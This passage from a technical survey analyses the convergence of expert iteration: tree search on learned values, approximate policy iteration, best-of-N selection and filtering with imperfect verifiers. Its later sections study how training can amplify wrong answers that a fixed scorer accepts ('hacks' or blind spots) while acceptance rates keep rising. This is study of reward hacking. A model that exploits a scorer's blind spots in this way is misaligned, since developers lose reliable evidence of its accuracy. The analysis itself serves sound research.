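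If positions can recur, heights don't exist and the induction cannot start. The usual proofs then discount later rewards by γ per step and show that each update is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the largest error by at least a fixed factor. As in the exact case, the factor is γ^h for an exhaustive search to depth h, since the learned values enter only at the leaves. Without discounting, the factor is 1, so the error need not shrink. For example, if every leaf value is 0.1 too high for the same player, the root value is also 0.1 too high at any search depth, unless the search reaches the end of the game. Go and chess programs normally maximise the undiscounted result, so the discounted theorems are at best an analogy for them, and the true outcomes at the end of the game have to correct the learned values.

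### Monte Carlo search on learned leaf values

Most games are too large to search exhaustively, so programs sample the game tree. In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári analysed UCT, the best-known way to do this, and claimed that its value estimate converges to the correct value. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found a gap in that proof.

UCT treats each position as a row of slot machines, one per move. It adds a bonus of the form √(log t / s) to a move's average result, where t counts the visits to the position and s the visits to the move. This bonus is right for machines that pay out independently from a fixed distribution, because the average of such payouts is exponentially unlikely to stray far from its mean. Inside a tree, however, a move's result depends on choices the search makes further down, and those choices depend on earlier simulations.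 The 2006 proof applied a lemma that requires a form of independence these results don't have. The lemma's conclusion may also not hold here, since earlier work had shown that even with ordinary slot machines, the total shortfall of a rule with this kind of bonus concentrates only polynomially around its mean.

Shah and colleagues repair the argument by changing the bonus to one that grows as t^(1/4)/s^(1/2). Leaving constants aside, a move with 100 of a position's 10,000 visits has a bonus of about 0.3 under the old rule and 1 under the new one. If the position's visits rise to 100 million while the move still has 100, the old bonus rises only to 0.43 and the new one reaches 10, so the new search returns to neglected moves far more often. AlphaGo Zero's bonus grows as t^(1/2)/s, which Shah and colleagues regard as qualitatively similar to theirs. Under both, a move's visits have to grow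 like √t to hold its bonus constant, whereas under the old rule log t is enough. But the theorem's search, unlike AlphaGo Zero's, doesn't weight the bonus by the apprentice's probabilities, so the proof doesn't cover a program whose apprentice gives a good move almost no probability.

With the new bonus, n simulations to depth h return a value whose average differs from the optimal value by at most

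γ^h · ε₀ + O(n^(−1/2)),

where ε₀ is the largest error in the leaf values. For γ = 0.9 and h = 10, leaf errors of up to 0.5 contribute at most 0.17. More simulations shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. The proof assumes deterministic moves, bounded rewards and a single best move at each position. The constant hidden in the second term matters too. In the bound for one position, it contains a factor that grows as the inverse square of the gap between the best move and the runner-up, so a gap of 0.01 costs a hundred times as much as a gap of 0.1.

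Part of the second term comes from averaging, because the search's value for a position includes simulations that tried bad moves. For this reason, *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2022) describes average backups as underestimates, and it describes maximum backups as overestimates. It proposes a tunable mean between the two. The convergence proof for this mean adapts the 2006 theorems, so it relies on the same disputed step.

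A value network creates a different problem from the one that Shah and colleagues fixed. Classical analyses of tree search assume that leaf scores are independent, unbiased samples. Random rollouts come close to this, at least as estimates of random play. If one rollout has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 from the same leaf has a standard error of 0.05. A network returns the same number each time, so 100 evaluations of one leaf give no more information than one. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) point out in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the scores of different leaves can't be assumed to be uncorrelated or unbiased either.

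When leaf errors are correlated, averaging can reduce them only so far. Suppose each leaf score has a random error with standard deviation 0.1. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 leaves reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the average still has a standard deviation of about 0.071, and an unlimited number of leaves would not bring it below 0.0707. Averaging doesn't reduce bias. The theorem of Shah and colleagues still holds because it doesn't assume that the leaf values are unbiased. Its ε₀ term includes all their errors, and only the discount reduces that term.

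Oren and colleagues focus mainly on searches that run many simulations in parallel, where several can reach the same leaf. They merge the duplicates and measure the batch by its effective sample size, one over the sum of the squared weights. If five of eight equally weighted simulations reach one leaf and the other three reach different leaves, the batch counts as about 2.3 evaluations instead of eight. They report that their search does as well as or better than the usual parallel methods in Go, chess and several other domains. This is evidence that duplicates affect playing strength, though it doesn't bear directly on whether training converges. They also note that existing searches work very well in practice despite violating the assumptions. Their formal definitions still distinguish improvement according to the search's values from improvement in true value, and the first doesn't guarantee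 the second when the search's values are approximate.

### Search, generalisation and exploration together

So far the search has improved the value at one position. For the whole loop to converge, the network also has to carry these improvements over to positions that the expert never searched. Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, set out what this takes in a method modelled on AlphaGo Zero, which they call Explore-Improve-Supervise. It relies on three conditions:

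1. **Improvement.** If the current values are wrong by at most ε in every state, a search from any state returns a value that is wrong by at most ζε on average, for some ζ below 1.
2. **Generalisation.** There is a finite set of representative states with the following property. If the training data include them, and the targets are wrong by at most ε, then the trained model is wrong by at most cε in every state, including the ones it never saw.
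3. **Exploration.** From any starting state, the program visits such a representative set within a finite expected number of steps.

In the proof, a round starts with a largest error of ε, which the search reduces to ζε on the training states. Learning then extends the new values to all states and may increase the error to cζε. If cζ is below 1, the error shrinks geometrically, and after L rounds it is at most (cζ)^L times the initial error. Shah and colleagues expect c to be above 1, because a model is unlikely to be more accurate on new states than on its training data. The search therefore has to reduce the error by a larger factor than learning increases it.

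A parallel argument covers the policy, using its distance from a softened version of the optimal policy in which each move's probability is proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)/τ) for a small τ. The optimal policy itself gives inferior moves zero probability, so the distance from it would be infinite for any policy that still gives them some probability.

Shah and colleagues prove all three conditions for one case, in which the expert is the corrected tree search, exploration is uniformly random, and the learner is a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts a state's value by averaging the search results of nearby states. For this learner, c = 4. If sampling error is negligible, ζ is γ^h, and the loop converges when 4γ^h is below 1. With γ = 0.9, 13 steps of lookahead are too few because 4γ^h is 1.017, but 14 steps reduce it to 0.915. The error bound then takes 52 rounds to shrink by a factor of 100.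 With 20 steps, 4γ^h is 0.486 and the same reduction takes seven rounds. With γ = 0.99, the condition requires 138 steps. With fewer steps than these thresholds, the bound doesn't shrink, but the actual values don't necessarily get worse.

The factor of 4 also requires the representative set to grow as the error falls. Nearest-neighbour learning works only if the optimal value changes smoothly from state to state and the data include enough close neighbours. If the states fill a d-dimensional cube, the method needs on the order of ε^(−(d+4)) samples to reach an error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can do better than ε^(−(d+2)). Shah, Xie and Xu had already proved the same rates for single-player problems. In two dimensions, halving the error takes 64 times as many samples. In ten dimensions, it takes about 16,000 times as many, and even the best possible method would need about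 4,000 times as many. The result is "nearly optimal" in its dependence on the dimension, but both rates require far too many samples for anything like a Go board. Smoothness is also doubtful in Go, where moving one stone to the next point can turn a won group into a lost one.

With a fixed network and a fixed amount of data, the error won't go to zero. If each round multiplies the error bound by cζ and learning adds a constant error b, the bound settles at b/(1 − cζ). For b = 0.01, this limit is about 0.12 with 14 steps of lookahead and about 0.02 with 20. Deeper search therefore lowers the limit as well as speeding up convergence.

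For programs like AlphaGo Zero, generalisation is the least well supported of the three conditions. Shah and colleagues write that deep networks generalise well in experiments but that a complete proof "seems beyond the reach of existing techniques". The condition is demanding because it concerns the largest error over all states, whereas training reduces the average error over the states in the data. A network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in a rare position. The exploration condition is also unproved for self-play, because the proof relies on uniformly random exploration, while AlphaGo Zero gets its positions from its own strong games. The improvement condition is proved for the corrected bonus and a discount below 1, but not for AlphaGo Zero's selection rule in an undiscounted game.

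### What value errors do to the policy

A small error in the values need not mean a small loss from acting on them. Suppose that in every round the program estimates the current policy's value with an error of at most ε in every state, and then switches to the move that looks best one step ahead. The classical bound for approximate policy iteration says that the policy's value eventually stays within

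2γε/(1−γ)²

of the optimum. The formula combines three effects. One move's estimate can be ε too high and another's ε too low, so the program can give up 2γε by choosing the wrong one. The new policy may make a mistake of this size at every later step as well, and the discounted sum of these losses contributes a factor of 1/(1−γ). Each round also starts from a policy that is already short of the optimum, and it removes only a fraction 1−γ of the old shortfall, which contributes the second such factor.

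With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. An error of ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 198, which guarantees nothing, since no policy can be more than 100 below the optimum. To guarantee a policy within 1 of the optimum, the estimates would have to be accurate to about 0.00005. The bound describes the worst case, in which the errors in every state push the program towards the wrong move, and this rarely happens in practice. Still, accurate values alone don't explain why the loop works.

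Lookahead helps a great deal here. When an exhaustive search to depth h picks the moves, the same reasoning gives

2γ^h·ε / [(1−γ)(1−γ^h)].

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound falls from 198 with one step of lookahead to 39 with five, 9 with twenty and 3 with fifty. A deeper search discounts the leaf errors more heavily, and each round also removes more of the old shortfall. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) similarly replaces one of the two factors 1/(1−γ) with a factor close to 1 when the lookahead is deep.

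### A backup that can make the values worse

These bounds assume that the program estimates the value of each new policy in full, which takes a lot of computation. A common shortcut is to follow the new policy for only m steps and then add the old value estimate of the state it reaches. With one-step search, this shortcut is known to be a contraction with factor γ. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) shows that it can fail when the search depth h is greater than one. The largest error may then grow by a factor of up to γ^m + γ^h, which is about 1.49 for γ = 0.9, h = 5 and m = 1.

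Their four-state example reaches the bound exactly. With γ = 0.9 and h = 2, going up from the start state earns 1 per step forever, which is worth 10. Going right earns 1.9 once and leads to a state where the agent can stay or move to a fourth state, earning nothing either way. The value estimates are 0 everywhere except in the state on the right, where the estimate is −10 and the true value is 0. The largest error is therefore 10.

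The two-step search finds that going up earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 before the search relies on a leaf value. Going right also gives 1.9, because the search can continue to the fourth state and avoid the bad estimate. The two moves tie, so the program may go right. If it then updates the start state from the actual reward and the old estimate of the next state, the result is 1.9 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.1. The correct value is 10, so the error has risen from 10 to 17.1.

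The update fails because the program chooses the move with one set of values and scores it with another. The search had already computed a value of 0 for the state on the right when choosing the move, but the update discarded it. Efroni and colleagues propose backing up the search's own value for the next state. In the example, this gives 1.9 and an error of 8.1, which is γ² times the old one. They prove that the largest error shrinks by a factor of γ^h in every exact round, whatever the value of m. The first round must satisfy a consistency condition, and setting every initial value to the lowest possible return ensures that it does.

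Their example shows that a single update can increase the error, not that repeated updates diverge. In an experiment on a toy problem, the corrected method did better than the shortcut. Earlier chess programs had used a similar backup as a heuristic. AlphaGo Zero avoids the problem because its value targets are game results. Except in resigned games, this corresponds to an unlimited m, so no old value estimate enters the target and the term γ^m disappears.

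### Learning from one game at a time

The results so far apply to algorithms that update every state, or at least a representative set, in every round. A program that learns from its own games updates only the states it visits, which depend on its current policy. Whether policy iteration converges under these conditions was a long-standing open problem. Winnicki and Srikant solved a version of it by adding lookahead.

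In each round of their algorithm, the program plays one trajectory with an h-step search. For each state on it, the program takes the rewards of the next m steps, adds the search's value for the state reached after them, and moves the stored value part of the way towards the total. All other states keep their old values. The stored values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1 under three assumptions. Every state must have a positive chance of being the starting state, the steps must shrink at a suitable rate so that noise averages out, and the lookahead must satisfy

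γ^(h−1) · [1 + 2(1+γ^m)/(1−γ)] < 1.

Deep lookahead makes the update a contraction towards the optimal values whichever trajectory the program follows. Each visit to a state then brings its value closer to the optimum on average, and it no longer matters that the program's history affects which states it visits. An earlier partial solution by Tsitsiklis used one-step search but had to update all states equally often.

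For long trajectories, the condition requires a search depth of h = 30 when γ = 0.9 and h = 529 when γ = 0.99. No exhaustive search goes that deep in a game with many moves, and a sampled search reaches such depths only along a few lines. The condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary. Winnicki and Srikant cite other results that do not require it when the states the optimal policy visits form a graph without cycles. They call this a strong assumption, but any game in which no position can recur satisfies it.

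They also cover values that are a weighted sum of fixed features, where the limit depends on how well the features can represent the values of the policies that arise. With γ = 0.9, long trajectories and a representation error of 0.01, the policy is guaranteed to be within about 0.87 of the optimum with 30 steps of lookahead and about 0.005 with 40. Both bounds are informative because the largest possible total is 10 when rewards or costs are between 0 and 1. This proof doesn't extend to deep networks, which learn their own features as they train.

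### Overvalued and undervalued lines

The requirement that every state can be a starting state rules out one of the main ways the loop can go wrong. A program that learns from its own games is much better at correcting values that are too high than values that are too low.

Suppose a program chooses between move A, which wins 50% of the time, and move B, which wins 70%. If it overvalues A at 0.9, it plays A, loses half the games, and lowers its estimate until B looks better. If it values A correctly but undervalues B at 0.4, it plays A forever. The results match its prediction of 0.5, so the training data contain no evidence of a mistake. The value loss on those data is at its minimum, and the policy has stopped changing.

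The same reasoning applies to any policy such a program converges to. By then, the value estimates for the moves it plays are correct, because true outcomes keep correcting them. Every other move has an estimate no higher than that of the chosen one. If one of those other moves is better, the program must be undervaluing it. True outcomes can therefore remove every overvaluation that affects play and still leave a bad policy.

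In a one-player problem, a natural remedy is to start with estimates that are too high, so that the program tries each option at least until poor results lower its estimate. This is harder in a two-player game, where a value that is too high for one side is too low for the other. Whether the error gets corrected depends on which player can choose to enter the position. If the value is too high for White and White can move into the position, White will do so and the results will correct the estimate. If only Black can move into it and both sides share one network, Black will avoid it and the error can persist. The four-stone pile wrongly valued at 0.9 was an example, since the player with five stones avoided handing it over.

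Deeper search provides some protection. An exhaustive search replaces the stored value of every position inside the tree with the result of looking further, so only wrong values at the leaves can cause errors. It misses a good move only if it undervalues the leaves on every line that shows the move is good. Sampled search is less reliable, because a low score for the first position after a move reduces the number of simulations that look beyond it. Oren and colleagues identify a related fault, which they call over-commitment to catastrophic returns. If four simulations through a position return 0.7 and a fifth tries a bad continuation and returns 0, the average drops to 0.56, even though a player who knew this would avoid that continuation. Their search reduces the weight of such returns after the evaluation. With the corrected bonus of Shah and colleagues, an ordinary search would also recover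 eventually, but this may take many more simulations than a program runs per move.

Random starting positions address the problem directly. If some training games begin after move B, their results raise its estimate to 0.7 whether or not the program would have chosen it. In Go, no practical number of random starts covers more than a tiny share of the positions, so the program must generalise to the rest. Wins in similar positions may raise the estimated value of a good line that the program never plays, but losses in positions that only look similar may lower it further. Researchers have found serious blind spots in Go programs that had trained on millions of their own games.

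## Mathematical results for a learned model that replaces the outcome

Backward induction and the contraction argument still work when a fixed learned model scores the endings, but the loop then converges to the policy that is optimal for the model's scores. How far this policy falls short of the best one on the true outcome depends mainly on where the model's errors lie, so a small average error is only weak evidence that the shortfall is small.

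### A scorer that is nearly right everywhere

Let R(y) be the true outcome of an ending y and R̂(y) the learned score, and suppose that the two differ by at most ε for every possible ending. Write J(π) for a policy's expected true outcome and Ĵ(π) for its expected score. These averages also differ by at most ε, whatever the policy. If π̂ maximises the score and π* maximises the true outcome, then

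J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π*) − ε ≥ J(π*) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher learned score than π̂. The true loss is therefore at most 2ε. If the loop stops at a policy whose learned score is δ below the best, the loss is at most 2ε + δ. The same argument applies to two-player games if J is a policy's result against its strongest opponent.

No smaller bound is possible. If two endings are worth 0.6 and 0.4, a scorer with ε = 0.1 can rate both at 0.5, and a program that then picks the worse one loses 0.2, which is 2ε. Unlike the bounds for errors in intermediate values, this bound doesn't grow with the length of the game, because the scorer's error enters only once, at the end.

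If true outcomes are 0 or 1 and ε is below 1/2, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, so choosing the highest-scoring answer loses nothing. For a checker that only accepts or rejects, a single mistake on any possible answer makes ε = 1. The resulting bound of 2 is useless because no policy can lose more than 1. A language model can produce far more answers than anyone could test, so in practice nobody can establish a small ε for all of them.

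### A scorer that is right on average

Developers can measure the model's average error on a sample. Suppose a problem has 1,000 endings, the best of them worth 0.95. The model scores 999 endings exactly but gives the remaining one, which is worth 0, a score of 1. Its average error over all the endings is 0.001. The policy that maximises the score always chooses the worthless ending, so it gets 0 instead of the 0.95 available. A test on 100 randomly chosen endings would miss the fault about 90% of the time.

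The average changes when the policy changes. Under uniform sampling the model errs by 0.001 on average, but on the endings that the trained policy reaches, it errs by 1. A general inequality relates the two. Let e be the model's root-mean-square error on answers drawn from a base policy π₀. For any other policy π, the average error is at most

e · √C, where C is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over answers y drawn from π.

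C measures coverage, and a low value means that π₀ often gives the answers that π gives. If π always gives a single answer, C is one divided by that answer's probability under π₀. In the example, e² = 0.001 and C = 1,000, so the bound is 1, which equals the error under the trained policy.

### Selecting the highest score

Estimates whose errors average zero can still mislead a program that picks the option with the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 100 such options, the average shortfall is about 2.5. The shortfall shrinks when the true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler later replaced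 their simulated figures for this effect, but the corrected figures show the same pattern.

Disappointment causes no loss here because every choice is equally good. A loss appears when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one good answer is worth 2 and gets exactly that score, while the other answers are worth zero and their scores have errors of standard deviation 1. With 10 worthless answers, at least one outscores the good answer about 21% of the time, and with 100, this happens about 90% of the time. Searching through more answers makes the choice worse, even though every score is unbiased.

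In expert iteration this kind of selection often takes the form of best-of-N, where the expert draws N answers from the apprentice and keeps the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far it falls short of any policy one might compare it with. Up to constants, and for outcomes between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

C · log(1/e)/N + e · √N,

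provided that N is somewhat larger than C. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because a larger batch is also more likely to contain an overrated one. The model's entire error could lie on answers that make up 1/N of the base policy's output. It could then overrate each of them by e√N, and a batch of N would include at least one about 63% of the time. For e = 0.01, the possible overrating is 0.1 with 100 samples and 1 with 10,000.

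Huang and colleagues prove that this growth occurs in some problems. They also show that even the best choice of N can leave a shortfall of order e^(2/3), which is 0.01 for e = 0.001. The limit for any method is lower, but every algorithm that uses the samples and scores still falls short by at least e√C/4 in some problems. For e = 0.01 and a good answer that the base policy gives 1% of the time, that is 0.025.

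Their alternative reaches this limit up to a constant factor. It gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · max(R̂(y) − λ, 0)/β, where λ makes the probabilities sum to one and β sets the degree of caution. An answer's probability can rise to only about 1/β times its old value, however high its score. With β = 0.1, the worthless ending from the earlier example would rise from 0.1% to about 1%, and drawing more samples would not raise it further. The cap also slows the rise of rare good answers. Choosing the best β requires knowing e and C, which a developer usually doesn't know.

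This theory covers one round of selection from a fixed base policy, but expert iteration repeats the selection. If the apprentice copies the expert exactly and the scorer is frozen, the best of N answers from the new apprentice has the same distribution as the best of N² from the old one, and k rounds are equivalent to best-of-N^k. Three rounds of best-of-10 therefore amount to best-of-1,000. In the example with 1,000 equally likely endings, four rounds of best-of-10 raise the probability of the worthless ending from 0.1% to 1%, 9.5%, 63% and then over 99.99%. With the 96 samples per problem that Uesato and colleagues used, two rounds would amount to best-of-9,216. The caps in the cautious method multiply in the same way, unless distance is measured from the original policy in every round.

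### Filtering with unreliable verdicts

The sample-and-filter form of expert iteration keeps every accepted answer instead of the top one. Suppose the scorer accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. If a share a of the apprentice's answers is correct, the accepted answers contain correct and wrong ones in the proportion a·t to (1−a)·f. An apprentice that fits them exactly has new odds

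a′/(1−a′) = (t/f) · a/(1−a).

Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by t/f. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the factor is 9. If 20% of answers are correct at the start, the odds go from 0.25 to 2.25 and then 20.25, so accuracy rises to 69% and then 95%. Accuracy approaches 100% even though the scorer never improves and 31% of the first round's training data is wrong.

This result relies on the scorer's errors being independent each time it judges the same answer, so that a wrong answer that passes once by luck will usually fail the next time. Many learned scorers instead return the same verdict whenever they see the same answer, even though their errors can look random in a test of many different answers. If such a scorer accepts a fixed 90% of the correct answers and a fixed 10% of the wrong ones, the first round still raises accuracy to 69%. After that, the apprentice gives only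 answers that the scorer accepts, so the second round leaves accuracy at 69%.

Now suppose the scorer always accepts one kind of wrong answer. At the start, 20% of answers are correct, 1% are of this kind, and 79% are wrong in other ways. In each round, filtering multiplies these shares by 0.9, 1 and 0.1, respectively, and the apprentice then rescales them to add up to 100%.

| Round | Correct | Wrong but always accepted | Acceptance rate |
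|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 66.9% | 3.7% | 66.9% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 5.6% | 87.0% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 6.4% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 91.3% |
| 20 | 70.9% | 29.1% | 92.9% |
| 29 | 48.5% | 51.5% | 95.1% |

Accuracy peaks at round 3, then declines, falling below half at round 29. The acceptance rate never falls, as the earlier proof about filtering shows, so a developer watching only that number would see steady improvement. The decline is slow because blind-spot answers become more common relative to correct ones only to the extent that the scorer rejects correct answers, which it does 10% of the time. If the scorer accepted every correct answer, the ratio of correct to blind-spot answers would stay at 20 to 1 and accuracy would settle at about 95%.

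Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random from systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. A random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error also depends on the question or on some other property of the answer, such as a keyword, so a model can learn to produce or avoid that property. The loop averages out random errors but amplifies systematic acceptances of wrong answers.

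Systematic rejections of correct answers are usually less harmful. If the scorer always rejects correct answers in one format, the apprentice trains on correct answers in other formats instead, provided it sometimes produces them. If the scorer rejects every answer to some type of question, the apprentice has no examples of that type to learn from.

### Conditions in the theories of noisy verifiers

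Most recent theory on this subject concerns reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, or verifier, rather than expert iteration by name. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study GRPO, a common training method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If w is the share of wrong answers, their idealised model gives

dw/dτ = −η · [(t − f)/σ] · w²(1 − w)²,

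where τ is training time, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Accuracy rises when t is greater than f, which is also the condition for the filter. The speeds differ, however. Filtering shrinks the odds of a wrong answer by a constant factor each round, whereas under GRPO the share of wrong answers eventually falls only in proportion to 1/τ if the checker sometimes rejects correct answers. Rad and colleagues conclude that when t exceeds f, noise changes the rate of learning and not its final result.

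That conclusion holds as long as t stays above f, but a blind spot can push f above t. At the start of the example, the scorer accepts 11% of all wrong answers, so t − f is 0.79. After three rounds, nearly all the remaining wrong answers belong to the blind spot, and the scorer accepts 93% of them. Accuracy starts to fall in the next round because this rate is higher than the 90% rate for correct answers. Rad and colleagues note that both rates may drift during training and that their equation then gives only the direction at that moment. Measuring t and f before training is therefore not enough to predict the final result.

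*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also treats the two kinds of error as random and develops corrections for them. If t and f are known, one can replace each verdict r with (r − f)/(t − f). With the rates above, an acceptance counts as 1.125 and a rejection as −0.125, so correct answers average 1 and ordinary wrong answers average 0. But wrong answers in the blind spot always receive 1.125, which is more than correct answers get on average. A correction for random error therefore does not remove this systematic error.

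In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) analyse noise that reverses every reward in a group together with probability p. Reversing all the rewards reverses the direction of the update, so the average update is 1 − 2p times the clean one, or 60% of it when p = 0.2. The calculation ignores clipping, a common limit on the size of updates. They redraw the noise each time a problem comes up and say their experiments do not model persistent blind spots, so their title is compatible with Egashira and colleagues' warnings. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

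Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, make nearly the opposite assumptions. Their verifier is fixed, accepts every correct answer and also accepts some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate. Let q be the share of hacks among accepted answers, and let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected answers fastest. Then q grows exactly when

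(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term is positive when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacks can reinforce their own growth. In the simplest case, the model is a softmax over three options, one answer of each kind, with a separate number stored for each. The expression then reduces to 2q − 1, so the hacked share grows once hacks outnumber correct answers.

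Gradient training can therefore lower accuracy where exact filtering would not. Suppose 10% of answers are correct, 60% are hacks and 30% are rejected. Filtering removes the rejected answers and raises accuracy to about 14%. In the three-answer model, a small gradient step raises the acceptance rate but lowers accuracy, because the hack is more common and gains probability so much faster that the correct answer loses some. Neither calculation fully describes a real neural network, where answers share parameters. The formula allows for this sharing, but its effect is hard to compute in advance. Sharing may explain why Egashira and colleagues saw some runs collapse even though the verifier in those runs accepted all correct answers. Exact filtering predicts only a plateau in that case.

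Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of training, including every answer, verdict and gradient, can't show whether any accepted answers are hacks. Training never used the true labels, so relabelling some accepted answers as wrong would leave the record unchanged. Swapping the labels of the hacks and the correct answers would also leave it unchanged, so no rule based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. The theorem allows every possible labelling of the accepted answers. A person who reads an accepted answer and finds it empty can rule out many of those labellings, but only by adding information that the verifier didn't provide.

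The same filtering arithmetic applies to the steps inside a solution. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study training on accepted solutions only. This training reinforces a step if a solution is more likely to be accepted when the model takes that step than when it doesn't. They prove that if the correct steps have a large enough advantage, the model learns the whole sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of its length.

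A poor starting model can remove that advantage. Suppose a sound first step leads to an accepted answer 20% of the time, because the model handles the later steps badly, and a shortcut succeeds 30% of the time. The ratio of these success rates is 2/3, so training suppresses the sound step, even though it would always succeed if the model handled the later steps correctly. This can happen even if the checker grades every final answer correctly, because final answers are only indirect evidence of a step's value.

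### Retraining the scorer

The scorer has been frozen so far, so it keeps scoring the same outputs wrongly while the apprentice shifts towards producing them. Retraining the scorer can correct these errors or make them permanent, depending on where the new labels come from.

Fresh true labels work best when they cover the current apprentice's answers, because the loop makes its most harmful errors more common and therefore easier to find. In the filtering example, only 1% of answers fall into the blind spot at the start, so a check of 100 random answers would miss it about 37% of the time. By round 3, the share is 6.4%, and a check of the same size would miss it about 0.1% of the time. Even careful labeling of the original apprentice's answers lacks this advantage.

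A small share of true labels is enough to reverse the decline in this example. Suppose that in each round, a random share u of answers gets a true label instead of the scorer's. Filtering then keeps correct answers at a rate of 0.9(1−u) + u and the blind spot's answers at a rate of 1 − u. Correct answers therefore increase relative to the blind spot's answers if u is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. If the scorer accepted only half of the correct answers, u would have to exceed 1/3.

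Moya and colleagues reach a similar condition for gradient training. They audit some accepted answers to find their true labels, then use those labels to correct the training. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull towards hacks, hacks become less likely and correct answers more likely. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, true verdicts at every tenth step mostly prevented plateaus, but one run needed them at every second step to avoid collapse.

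If the scorer wrongly rejects a rare kind of correct answer and filtering has eliminated it, true labels on later samples will not correct the error, because none of those samples will contain such an answer. As with undervalued moves in games, the remedy is to look beyond the current policy's choices, in this case by labelling some answers that the apprentice would not give.

Labels that the loop itself produces can't provide this correction. If a scorer is trained on its own verdicts, each answer it accepts becomes an example of a correct one. Its predictions already match its labels, so the training loss is zero even if many of those answers are wrong. Retraining may turn random errors into systematic ones, because a wrong answer accepted once by chance trains the scorer to accept similar answers.

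Learned values have the same problem when they are trained only on other learned values. Suppose a program can move back and forth between states A and B, and in A it can also stop and collect 0.5. Cycling forever earns nothing, so the best policy is to stop. But suppose the value network assigns 0.9 to both states, and each state's training target is the best value one step ahead. The target for A is the larger of 0.5 and V(B), which is 0.9. The target for B is V(A), also 0.9. Both targets match the stored values, so training changes nothing and the program cycles forever. A deeper search doesn't help, because every path that stays in the cycle ends at a leaf that the network values at 0.9.

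Discounting would eventually correct this error. With γ = 0.99, each update multiplies the false value by 0.99, and stopping becomes the better choice at the 59th update. A true outcome would also correct it, for example if the rules ended the game after 100 moves and recorded a zero. But discounting can't correct a learned score for a finished answer, because the other values are computed from that score.

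### Learned transition rules

A learned model can also replace the rules that determine which state follows an action. The search then explores a predicted world, and its plan can fail even if it scores every state correctly. Sun and colleagues analyse this case in Theorem 3.1 of *Dual Policy Iteration*. They assume that the cost of each action is known, and they fit the transition model to runs of the current apprentice π_n in the real system. Let δ be the model's average error on those runs, measured by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the predicted and real probabilities of any event. The expert η_n must again stay within α of the apprentice's choices on average, but it is now the policy that looks best in the model. With J again a cost, the theorem states that

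J(η_n) ≤ J(π_n) − Δ_n(α) + O(γδ/(1−γ) + γα/(1−γ)²).

Δ_n(α) is what the best policy within the limit would gain if the planner knew the true rules. The other two terms are what the planner may lose by relying on the model. These rates apply when costs are scaled to total at most 1.

The proof compares η_n with that best policy. η_n scores at least as well in the model, so it can be worse in reality only if the model is wrong about states that one of the two visits. The training data come from the states that π_n visits, and α limits how much these can differ from the states that the two policies visit. If two policies differ by α in their choices, the differences in the discounted time they spend in each state add up to at most 2α/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, changing 1% of the choices can move up to 10% of a policy's discounted time to other states, and with γ = 0.99 it can move all of it.

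Local accuracy therefore lowers the δ term, and it is much easier to achieve than accuracy everywhere because the apprentice's own runs supply the data. But even perfect accuracy on those runs does not change the α term. Suppose the apprentice always takes the long road, and the model wrongly predicts that a bridge on a shorter route will hold. The apprentice never uses the bridge, so δ is zero, but a planner free to choose any policy would cross it every time. This is the optimizer's curse again, because the planner picks the route with the best predicted outcome and that prediction is false.

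The theorem is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for guaranteeing an improvement. With costs on this scale, a change of size α can lower the total by at most α/(1−γ), which is 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01. The α term is 0.9 before it is multiplied by its constant, which is above 1 according to the lemmas behind it. Because this term exceeds the largest possible reduction, the inequality can't establish that the expert is better than the apprentice. Shrinking α doesn't help because both quantities shrink together. Real model errors are probably much milder than the worst case, which assumes that the model is completely wrong where there are no data.

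The limit on change also gives the next model data about the bridge before the policy relies on it. If the planner may shift only a small part of its choices to the bridge and the apprentice copies some of that shift, the next runs in the real system will include a few crossings. After refitting on their results, the model can predict the collapse.

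## Training experiments in games

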